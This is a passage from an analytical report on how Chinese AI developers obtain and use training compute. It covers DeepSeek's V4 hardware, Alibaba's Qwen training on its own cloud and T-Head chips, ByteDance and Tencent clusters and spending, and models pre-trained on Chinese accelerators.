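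Liang also put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He presumably meant Hopper chips. If so, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 of them, or their equivalent, in early 2026. SemiAnalysis had estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had well over twice that much computing power a year earlier. Liang may have left out High-Flyer's share and old or weak chips, or SemiAnalysis's estimate may have been too high. It is unclear from the transcript which explanation is right, but Liang's figure makes the estimate of 50,000 look less secure.

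The best-known number in the leak is an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang reportedly equated to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series, the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against the chips' specifications and found it reasonable for inference, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. For training, he estimates that one GB300, a recent Blackwell product, does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. The allocation also doesn't show that DeepSeek had received the chips. Liang spoke of buying Huawei's 950 series and expected the large systems built from it only in the third or fourth quarter of the year.

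He said DeepSeek would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s to train a model as large as the world's biggest, not counting chips for research. Even spending all of 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) would not be enough, he said. He had made a similar complaint in 2024, saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

### Which chips trained V4?

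DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes on April 24, 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the figures needed to estimate the pre-training compute of both.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

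Training V4-Pro took about three times as much computation as training V3, which is still feasible on a modest owned cluster. At the speed DeepSeek got when training V3, 8,000 H800s would finish V4-Pro's pre-training in about 41 days. We therefore can't tell from the model's size whether DeepSeek had newer chips.

Public statements about the training hardware are less clear than the headlines. Huawei announced within hours of the release that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters account in The Daily Star, *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek itself said it had trained the new model on Huawei's Ascend processors. The Reuters account is safer to rely on because it is narrower and names the company that made the statement. Quartz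 (2026) reported that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was unknown.

Huawei's statement leaves open which chips did most of the pre-training. Flash accounts for only about a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute, so even if Huawei chips did all of Flash, other chips could have done the remaining four-fifths. "Part of the training" could also refer only to post-training, which was elaborate for V4. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, using selected examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate them.

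Post-training of this kind suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does. Cunningham explains that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which is much the same work as answering users. Many separate copies of the model can do this at once, and a failed chip holds up only its own copy. In pre-training, one slow machine can delay thousands of others. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since post-trained the V4 models on Ascend chips, which shows that it can be done but not that DeepSeek did it.

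DeepSeek reported that it had tested, on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, its method of spreading a model's experts across many chips. This has encouraged stronger claims, and the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) treats it as a milestone. But developers also use this method to run finished models. The test shows that DeepSeek prepared V4 to run on Ascend chips, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

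The evidence that DeepSeek uses Huawei chips is strongest for inference. Huawei supports V4 across its range of large Ascend systems, and Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they ran mostly V4 Flash, or 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they ran only V4 Pro. He estimates DeepSeek's business demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so a fleet of that size could plausibly serve the company's paying customers and do much of its post-training. He concludes that this doesn't show that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, and thinks the company still seems to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important runs.

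DeepSeek more likely pre-trained V4-Pro on Nvidia chips than on Huawei's, though this is an inference from circumstances that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. On Cunningham's assumptions, 16,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could complete the pre-training in about two months, but Huawei wasn't due to launch the 950DT until the fourth quarter of 2026, long after V4 came out. With Huawei chips, DeepSeek would have had to use older Ascends, and the 910C doesn't directly support the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek's recent models depend on.

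### The Blackwell allegation

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the account and that the kind of smuggling described seemed far-fetched, but that it pursues any tip it receives. In February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips. Reuters could not learn how the official got this information.

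An official may have access to intelligence that journalists and analysts can't see, and two news organisations heard similar claims. But the two reports may share a source, and the administration was arguing over chip exports at the time, so an official could have had reasons to make the claim public. The allegation could also be partly true, if DeepSeek used some Blackwell chips for experiments or post-training but did the main run on H800s.

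DeepSeek's silence about V4's Nvidia hardware is weak support for the allegation that it used Blackwell chips. The company named its chips for V3, and it may have stopped doing so because it later used chips it wasn't supposed to have. But Beijing was also pressing technology companies to use Chinese chips, so DeepSeek may have wanted to avoid crediting Nvidia for a model launched alongside Huawei. DeepSeek didn't need Blackwell chips to produce V4, since 8,000 H800s could have done the job in six weeks, although Blackwell chips would have been faster. The allegation is credible but unproven. If true, it shows that DeepSeek depended on American chips and got around the export controls, but not that it depended on anyone's cloud.

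### The planned site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek plans to use Chinese chips in its next large cluster. The company is building a data centre at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of about one gigawatt, part owned and part leased. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing Bloomberg interviews with people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs there. That would be roughly 94,000 H100-equivalents, based on the average per chip implied by Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's 2026 chips, or a little more than Huawei's whole Horinger campus held in August.

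The chips would use only part of the site's planned power. Cunningham puts the power draw of 16,000 older Ascends at about 23 megawatts. At the same rate, 160,000 would draw about 230 megawatts, less than a quarter of the planned total.

Filling DeepSeek's order may take more than a year, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), because Huawei has other customers and a shortage of advanced memory and other parts limits its output of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands this year. DeepSeek has a strong reason to wait. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limits how many requests V4-Pro can handle, and that it expects to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei ships its 950 systems in volume.

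Unless the lease covers computing equipment as well as land and buildings, it doesn't make DeepSeek less self-sufficient than Liang's remark about building its own clusters suggests. Even if equipment is included, the site is in China, where an American rule on cloud providers would have little force.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the 160,000 chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them, although Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well. The company could change its mind if the chips and their software prove reliable, since 160,000 is not far short of the 200,000 that Liang reportedly thought he would need to train a model as large as the world's biggest. Even if it doesn't, the site could increase DeepSeek's training capacity, because the company has served users on the same kind of Nvidia chips that it trained V3 on, and moving that work to Huawei chips would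 free the Nvidia chips for training.

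## How does Alibaba train Qwen on its own cloud?

The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba develops the Qwen models and owns Alibaba Cloud, so its model developers train on the same kind of computers that the cloud division rents to the public. DeepSeek, by contrast, built its clusters mainly for its own use. Alibaba says it does some of its Qwen training on chips it designed, but it hasn't disclosed how much, or which chips and locations it used to pre-train each model.

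### Four businesses in one group

T-Head, a wholly owned Alibaba subsidiary, designs accelerators called Zhenwu. Alibaba Cloud installs them in data centres alongside other companies' chips and rents out the computing power. The Qwen laboratories use some of that power to train models. Alibaba then publishes the weights of some models for anyone to download, charges developers for access through a platform called Bailian, and builds the models into its own apps.

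Alibaba's accounts now divide the group in roughly the same way. Its *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) lists the cloud business and T-Head in one division, and the model laboratories, the Qwen app and a workplace agent called QwenWork in another.

Outside customers use the same kinds of machines as the Qwen team. By August 2026, more than 650 of them had used Zhenwu chips through Alibaba Cloud for work that included training. The cloud's software manages clusters that mix Alibaba's chips with chips from other companies. Alibaba cited an estimate by the research firm Omdia that it had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, more than any other company.

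The Qwen team also uses software that Alibaba sells. In September 2026, Alibaba advertised its Platform for AI, a commercial service for training and running models, with the example of a Qwen post-training job that took five days (Alibaba 2026). The example is marketing and omits the type and number of chips, but Alibaba had little reason to lie about its own developers using the platform. They may not share clusters with customers, since a large pre-training run needs a cluster to itself.

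### Who gets the chips?

Alibaba can't buy as many chips as it could use, so the chips its Qwen team uses reduce the number Alibaba Cloud can rent to customers. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September that shortages in the AI data centre supply chain were limiting the growth of the cloud's computing power, according to The Paper's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：计划训练5万亿至10万亿参数新模型，2032年阿里云数据中心规模将超20GW* (2026). In November he said AI computing power would be especially scarce in China over the next two years (Eastmoney's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：AI算力全球依然供不应求 国内近两年尤其紧缺* (2026)).

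Alibaba has not published a rule for dividing chips between the two, and its results provide only indirect evidence of the Qwen team's share. The table combines the June results with figures for the following quarter from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, whole group | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Revenue, cloud and T-Head | 48.4 | 61.0 |
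| Revenue from AI-related cloud products | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Revenue, model laboratories and apps | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Adjusted loss, model laboratories and apps | 13.9 | 10.5 |

The cloud division's revenue includes sales to other parts of Alibaba, which the group subtracts when it calculates its overall revenue. In the June quarter, the division's total revenue and its revenue from outside customers both grew by 45%, so internal sales must have grown at about the same rate. In the September quarter, total revenue grew by 53% and outside revenue by 64%, so internal sales grew more slowly than outside sales. The Qwen team's share of the AI chips could still have risen, because internal sales also include ordinary computing for Alibaba's shopping sites and Alibaba doesn't disclose the prices it charges itself.

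Alibaba's laboratories had revenue of 3.3 billion yuan and a loss of 13.9 billion in the June quarter, which implies costs of about 17.2 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). That total is an upper limit on what they paid for computing. They evidently pay for at least some of it, because Alibaba attributed their larger loss to more investment in AI and to the cost of inference for the Qwen app. But the limit is too high to be of much use. It is about 450 times the notional $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's V3 training run, and it also includes salaries, other operating costs and inference for the app's users.

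Wu has reasons to favour both outside customers and Qwen. According to 饶, he has kept a target of more than $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. In the September quarter the cloud division's revenue was about $9 billion, or $36 billion at an annual rate, even with internal sales included. The target gives Alibaba a reason to rent chips out, sometimes to Qwen's competitors, since AI laboratories are among the customers behind the cloud's growth. Alibaba also owns a stake in one competitor, Moonshot. But Wu plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, two to four times the size of Qwen3.8-Max, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August. To give one of the planned models priority, he can hold back capacity from the market, which an ordinary tenant cannot do.

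### What Alibaba is spending

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest more than 380 billion yuan (about $55 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. By November its managers thought the figure might be too low, according to MarketBeat's (2025) summary of their call with analysts.

They were probably right. Spread evenly, the three-year plan would come to just under 32 billion yuan a quarter, and the group spent more than twice that in the June quarter of 2026. Its capital spending over the two quarters in the table was 118 billion yuan, almost a third of the plan. In August it also raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares, all of it meant for AI and roughly enough to pay for another quarter like June's.

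Alibaba attributed part of the increase in capital spending to the timing of purchases, higher prices for chip components and more CPUs (ordinary processors) for customers' AI agents, so not all of the money went on accelerators. The spending figure also covers the whole group, and Alibaba doesn't separate training from inference.

In September 2026 Wu set a longer-term goal for Alibaba Cloud to operate more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Goldman Sachs and other institutions put its present capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭首要给20GW“找工作”*. Most of that presumably runs ordinary servers, because at 1.4 kilowatts per H100, 4 gigawatts would power nearly 3 million H100s, more than all Chinese companies together probably owned at the end of 2025. The 20-gigawatt goal is therefore a poor guide to future training capacity. The Paper also reports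 that Alibaba plans to expand with partners, who may own some of the buildings or equipment that Alibaba operates.

Two months later Wu told analysts that he might have to lower the target. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that he blamed new export controls on computing equipment and expected the cloud business to grow 30–45% in 2027, down from the current 53%. He expected growth to return to 50% or more in 2028, as output of Chinese computing products increased. Alibaba expects T-Head to supply most of its additional AI computing power after 2027.

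Wu's forecast is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to make it too pessimistic. It implies that Alibaba still depends on foreign supplies for part of its business, because foreign export controls would hardly slow the company down if T-Head could already meet its needs. That part may not be Qwen, since the controls could mainly affect what Alibaba Cloud can offer customers in its data centres abroad.

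### T-Head chips in Qwen training

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes the chip Alibaba announced in August 2025 as an inference chip. By March 2026, according to AI钦天监's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026), Alibaba was reporting that T-Head had delivered 470,000 accelerators. Alibaba also said it was using them on a large scale to train and run Qwen and to serve outside customers. Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：已正式申请平头哥独立上市* (2026) puts the total at 560,000 by April.

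The 560,000 chips are equivalent to about 84,000 H100s, at the 0.15 of an H100 per chip that ChinaTalk's estimate implies. Some of the chips may also be outside Alibaba's data centres, since Hugging Face mentions that other Chinese infrastructure projects were installing the company's chips.

There are still enough T-Head chips to train a large model. At 40% utilisation, 70,000 of them, an eighth of the April total, could in theory complete a pre-training run the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in about 27 days. Actual utilisation would probably be lower, because getting 70,000 weak chips to work together is much harder than getting 10,000 strong ones to, with more links to keep busy and more parts that can fail. Alibaba's latest network design can connect more than 130,000 ports in one cluster, so size alone doesn't rule out such a run, but no published figure shows that Alibaba has used that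 many T-Head chips in a single run.

On November 19, 2026, Wu went further than the March statement and told analysts that Alibaba was training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips (TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026)). It isn't certain which model he meant. Alibaba had announced in September that Qwen 4 was in training, but 饶 reports that Alibaba released Qwen4-Max that same month. If that is right, Wu may have meant a successor.

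T-Head released the Zhenwu M890 in May, and Alibaba was installing it in large numbers by September. Its replacement, the V900, should be three times as powerful, and Alibaba claims a V900 cluster could grow to 500,000 chips, but the chip won't be in mass production until early 2027. A model already in training is therefore presumably running mainly on M890s or older chips.

T-Head chips are very probably doing some of the training, because Wu was addressing investors and could not safely mislead them. It is unclear how much they do. Wu's statement would be true if they did all of the pre-training, but also if they did only some reinforcement learning while Nvidia chips did the rest. He also had reason to put it strongly, because Alibaba had announced plans nine days earlier to list T-Head's shares in Hong Kong, and because Beijing was pressing technology companies to use Chinese chips.

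Other remarks on the same call suggest that the change is incomplete. Wu said that infrastructure based on the group's own chips will "gradually" take on training and inference for Alibaba and its cloud customers, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). He also said that more capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of new models easier to control, which implies that chip supply still affects when Alibaba can train them. Alibaba has also paid deposits for new accelerators from Huawei, T-Head's main Chinese competitor, according to April press reports cited by AI钦天监.

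Even less is known about earlier models. Alibaba's results give the size of Qwen3.8-Max but not its training hardware, the number of chip-hours or the site. Alibaba published the weights, but they don't show which chips were used. Outsiders can't work out the location from a list of data centres either. Alibaba Cloud has five in Malaysia and is expanding in Europe and the Middle East. Press reports have placed some Qwen training in Southeast Asia, but AI钦天监 rightly warns against counting every foreign site as a training base.

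T-Head's share listing may fill part of the gap. T-Head will remain an Alibaba subsidiary, but investors will want to know how much of its revenue comes from Alibaba. That question is likely to weigh on its valuation, according to Caixin's *阿里拆分芯片子公司平头哥独立上市 年化营收规模达百亿元级别* (2026). A prospectus would normally disclose T-Head's sales to Alibaba, at least in yuan if not in number of chips, but probably not how many chips the Qwen team used.

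### Neither plain ownership nor plain renting

Where Alibaba Cloud owns the equipment, Qwen trains on owned clusters, in the sense that the chips belong to the developer's corporate group. But the Qwen team works much like a cloud customer. It uses a commercial platform, its division bears computing costs, and it competes with paying customers for capacity. Google has a similar arrangement, with its own chips, cloud and models. OpenAI, by contrast, has contracts with its providers that either side can enforce.

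Sharing a cloud with paying customers gives Alibaba an advantage over a developer with only its own cluster, such as DeepSeek, which has to find its own use for every chip it buys. Customers' payments help to finance Alibaba's data centres, and when a training run ends Alibaba can rent the chips out instead of leaving them idle.

It also makes customer verification of little use, because Alibaba Cloud already knows who the Qwen team is. The threat of cutting off a suspicious customer means little as well, because Wu is Alibaba Cloud's chief executive and also runs the group that contains both the cloud business and the Qwen team.

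A requirement to report large training runs would have more effect than an identity check, because Alibaba Cloud could presumably measure Qwen's runs as it does any customer's. But in China, only the Chinese government could impose that requirement and check the reports. American officials have more influence over Alibaba's supply of foreign chips, and Wu's lower forecast suggests that this influence is real. However, it comes from export controls and doesn't depend on verifying cloud customers.

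## How do ByteDance and Tencent equip their own data centres?

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, buys accelerators mainly for its own services and trains its models on them, usually in leased buildings. Its engineers have published papers about training runs on roughly 10,000 Nvidia chips. Its total stock is much less certain, because ByteDance is private and nearly all figures for its spending come from unnamed people or a broker's estimate. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, also trains on its own stock of Nvidia chips, but has warned that new American restrictions will slow its AI business.

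### Volcano Engine

ByteDance's research group, Seed, develops the models behind Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Its cloud division, Volcano Engine, sells other businesses cloud services and access to the company's models, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). ByteDance first needed computers to recommend videos and place adverts, and began selling cloud services later, whereas Alibaba had a large cloud business long before it had a language model.

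Outside customers probably get little of ByteDance's best hardware. Omdia found in July 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were using their Nvidia H800s and H20s mainly to develop their own models, and were not offering many of them in their clouds (summarised in TechIntelPro's *Omdia* (2025)). Volcano Engine can still earn money from such chips by charging for each token that ByteDance's models process, but customers who buy tokens don't control the chips, so these sales don't give other developers any more capacity to rent for training.

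But it competes with Seed for chips, and the competition will probably grow. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, promised more resources for business customers.

### Clusters in the Seed papers

The best evidence about ByteDance's training hardware comes from its engineers' papers on using large clusters efficiently. *MegaScale* (2024) describes "dedicated AI clusters" that ByteDance built for training language models. In September 2023 the largest had more than 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. The engineers tested their software on up to 12,288 chips with a 175-billion-parameter model.

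These tests show the cluster's size, but they aren't evidence of a frontier training run. The engineers measured how long the model would take to train on 300 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb needs about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 9,600 Nvidia Hopper chips on which ByteDance pre-trained two models for its own products. Training took three months for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with more than 70 billion parameters, and one month for a mixture of experts with more than 200 billion parameters in total. This cluster had fewer chips than the 2023 one but could do about two and a half times as much arithmetic, because each Hopper chip is roughly three times as fast as an Ampere chip.

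At 40% utilisation, 9,600 Hopper chips would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, three times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But a dense model of 70 billion parameters would have to train on about 70 trillion tokens to use that much, more than twice as many as V4-Pro did, so the true utilisation was probably lower. Even at 20%, the run would have used about 1.5 times the pre-training compute of V4-Pro, which came out at least six months later.

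Wan and colleagues also counted 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform over three months, or more than 8,000 a day. Nearly all of them must have been small, and running this many gives ByteDance a good reason to own its chips.

The paper also describes a larger cluster of 16,384 L20s, which ByteDance used to test how quickly training could restart after a fault. The L20 is an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that does about an eighth as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to only about 2,000 H100s.

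ByteDance now discloses less. *ByteScale* (2025) mentions a production cluster of more than 12,000 chips but omits their type and exact number for business reasons. *MegaScale-Omni* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says only that ByteDance trains its models for text, images and sound on "thousands of" chips, though it reports that one run averaged about 8 million tokens per second. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take about 22 days, but nobody can work out how much computing power the run needed without knowing the model's size.

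*MegaScale* is fairly clear that ByteDance built its own clusters, but the later papers refer to production clusters without naming an owner or a country. Each Hopper chip in the 9,600-chip cluster had 80 gigabytes of memory, which rules out the H20 and H200 and leaves the H800 and H100. ByteDance could have bought H800s for use in China until October 2023, or used H100s in Malaysia or another country where it leases capacity. Omdia's finding about the H800 stocks makes an owned cluster in China more likely.

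### How much does ByteDance spend?

The table shows reported capital spending, which covers buildings and networks as well as chips. The 2026 figures are successive versions of a plan.

| Year | Billion yuan | Reported split |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 80 | About 20 for chips in China |
| 2025 | About 150 | About half abroad |
| 2026, plan in December 2025 | 160 | 85 for AI processors |
| 2026, plan in early May | More than 200 | Larger share for Chinese chips |
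| 2026, under discussion in late May | Up to about 470 ($70 billion) | Not reported |

The broker Zheshang Securities estimated ByteDance's 2024 capital spending at $11 billion, the highest of any Chinese technology company that year (Saxena, *China's ByteDance to Spend $22 Billion on Tech in 2025*). Two people told Reuters that ByteDance had set aside more than 150 billion yuan for 2025 and would spend about half of it abroad, mainly on data centres and networking equipment (The Star, *ByteDance plans US$20bil capex in 2025, mostly on AI, sources say*, 2025). The Financial Times later put actual spending at about the same level.

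An earlier Financial Times report divided the money differently, according to TechNode (2025). It said ByteDance would spend 40 billion yuan on AI chips in China in 2025, twice as much as the year before, and $6.8 billion abroad to improve its ability to train models. ByteDance denied this. But the two amounts add up to about 90 billion yuan, which is what Zheshang expected the company to spend on computing power and data centres out of a total of 160 billion. This makes the report more believable, unless both figures came from the same source.

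ByteDance's first spending plan for 2026 was not much larger than its spending for 2025. SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) reports that slightly more than half of the planned amount was for processors to be used in both training and inference. In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported an increase to more than 200 billion yuan. Part of the increase went on higher prices for memory chips, so ByteDance's computing power would grow more slowly than its budget.

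Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion, more than twice the earlier figure. That would equal about half of the $139 billion that the research firm Rhodium Group estimates 13 listed Chinese companies together plan to spend on AI infrastructure this year (Stan (2026), in *China’s AI financing gap*). ByteDance isn't listed, so its spending would be on top of that total.

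ByteDance could probably find the $70 billion. It made a profit of about $50 billion in 2025 and another $20 billion in the first half of 2026, and has since borrowed about $30 billion from banks. Finding enough chips to buy is harder, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

### Which chips does it buy?

Reports on ByteDance's orders rarely give the number of chips delivered. Reuters described the company in 2024 as the biggest buyer of the H20, so it may have several hundred thousand of the 1.5 million sold in China. But even 400,000 H20s would have only as much computing power as 60,000 H100s.

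The H200 would have been much more useful for training. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* reports that ByteDance intended to buy 20,000 at about $20,000 each if the two governments agreed. It hoped to buy far more later. GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*, citing Reuters, puts ByteDance's possible spending on Nvidia chips in 2026 at about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion), enough for around 700,000 H200s at that price. If Grunewald is right that only about 40,000 had reached mainland China by November, ByteDance got a small fraction of what it hoped to buy.

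It has also tried to buy chips that Nvidia doesn't make for data centres. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, with a total list price of more than $35 billion, or just under $12,000 each. Nvidia told customers that it couldn't guarantee delivery (ChinaTechNews' *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026)). The order is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't yet show that the companies have gained any capacity. Workstation cards would presumably suit inference better than large training runs, in which thousands of chips communicate constantly.

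In January 2025, Reuters named the Chinese suppliers Huawei and Cambricon, alongside Nvidia, as main beneficiaries of ByteDance's budget. AI钦天监 notes that ByteDance and Tencent were among the companies that reportedly paid deposits in April 2026 for Huawei's next chips. *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker* (Chen, 2026) describes a ByteDance plan to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company in Shanghai. None of these reports shows that Seed has pre-trained a model on Chinese chips.

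ByteDance's chip project has several parts, and press accounts of it are hard to reconcile. Liu and Osawa, in *China’s ByteDance Developing New AI Chips Like Those from Nvidia Partner Groq*, report a chip for running models cheaply, with memory technology that would come from the Chinese start-up InnoStar. In June 2026 the American company Qualcomm was in talks to design other chips, possibly including a video processor that ByteDance wanted in production by the end of the year (RYT9, *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance*, 2026). Qualcomm is also helping ByteDance secure manufacturing capacity for a CPU due in early 2027, according to Chen's *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (2026). By October ByteDance was also in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips from MediaTek, according to Sunil's *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips* (2026).

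When these reports give a purpose for ByteDance's custom chips, it is inference, video or general computing. Alibaba says it already does some of Qwen's training on its own chips, and ByteDance seems to be well behind on this. ByteDance's chips could still help Seed indirectly by taking over work that now occupies Nvidia hardware.

### Owned chips in leased buildings

SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance uses about a fifth of China's data centre capacity, more than any other company, according to ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026). That comes to nearly 5 gigawatts, most of it in leased buildings. As at Alibaba, most of the power must go to ordinary servers.

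VNET, one of ByteDance's landlords, is a Chinese company that acquires land, builds data halls, buys electricity and rents out server racks. ByteDance has been VNET's fastest-growing large corporate customer in the past two years (华尔街见闻's *草原上的“Token工厂* (2026)). Such a landlord knows who its tenants are and how much electricity they use. But it doesn't run their machines, so it can't count their FLOP as a cloud provider can, and a rule written for cloud providers might not cover it.

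ByteDance is now moving towards sites of its own. Ma reports in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure* that it set up subsidiaries this year in Ulanqab, where DeepSeek is also building, and in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia. An industry source told Ma that companies often put training in such remote places because land and electricity are cheap and training doesn't need to be near users.

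DoNews' *Token之都”为什么是乌兰察布* (2026) reports that ByteDance has already invested 82 billion yuan in Ulanqab and plans a new campus of 5 to 6 gigawatts there. It also counts four new ByteDance subsidiaries in Inner Mongolia, with registered capital totalling 4.5 billion yuan. ServerNews describes the same 5 to 6 gigawatts as the subject of talks with data centre operators, which would make ByteDance a tenant again. Either way, little of this capacity will be ready soon. All the data centres in Ulanqab together had only about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025, and a manager at Envision, an energy company building there, expects most of the promised capacity to arrive after 2028.

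Some training may already happen in Ulanqab. The city's data bureau lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek as having projects there to train large models, according to 虎嗅网's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026). The bureau is trying to attract investors, though, and may define training projects loosely. A large ByteDance site in the city isn't necessarily for training, because the 4.2-millisecond round trip to Beijing by optical fibre is short enough to serve users in the capital.

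### Tencent

Tencent trains the Hunyuan models and, like ByteDance, bought Nvidia chips in quantity while it could. Omdia's research from the summer of 2025 gives Hunyuan-Large as an example of a model that Tencent trained on its own Nvidia chips. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, but he didn't say how many it had, and his forecast depended on how much larger each generation would be. Tencent had just finished a buying spree when he spoke, and had spent 39 billion yuan on AI in the last quarter of 2024, according to RTÉ. That was about half of what ByteDance is thought to have spent on everything that year.

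Tencent has since supported a Chinese supplier, the chip designer Enflame. About 84% of Enflame's revenue in 2025 came from business connected with Tencent, according to Enflame's listing documents. This shows that Enflame relies heavily on Tencent, but it is little evidence of how much Tencent uses Enflame's chips. China's smaller chipmakers had together supplied only about 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Enflame isn't among the leaders of that group, so it can have provided only a modest amount of computing power. Tencent hasn't disclosed whether it trains Hunyuan on any Enflame chips.

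Lau's 2025 remark about having enough chips is now well out of date. Tencent's cash flow has turned negative, and in November 2026 it warned that new American restrictions on Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad would slow the growth of its AI business, according to Stan. Tencent had recently agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. It wanted them for developing models as well as AI agents, which suggests that the stock Lau described no longer met all its needs.

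## Which large models have been trained on Chinese chips?

Huawei and the food-delivery company Meituan have each pre-trained a model on Chinese accelerators, using about as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Other developers have used Chinese chips for smaller runs or only for post-training. But Meituan's model is less capable than frontier models, and the developers of China's strongest models seem to keep their Nvidia chips for pre-training.

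| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips | Whose cluster? | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (135 billion parameters) | Pre-training and post-training | 8,192 Ascends | Huawei's | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion) | All stages | About 6,000 Ascends | Huawei's | Huawei |
| LongCat 2.0 (1.6 trillion) | All stages | More than 50,000, make not named | Probably Meituan's | Meituan |
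| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion) | Further training of the finished model | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Not named | Shenzhen government and the research team |
| Seed-OSS (size not given) | Pre-training | Not named | Not named | ByteDance |

### Baidu and the early models

Like Alibaba, the search company Baidu designs its own accelerators, called Kunlun, runs them in its own cloud and develops its own models, called Ernie. In July 2025, however, Epoch AI still listed Baidu among the Chinese developers that relied mainly on Nvidia. Huawei was also sending engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them move their training code to Ascend chips, which suggests that Kunlun chips did not yet meet Baidu's needs.

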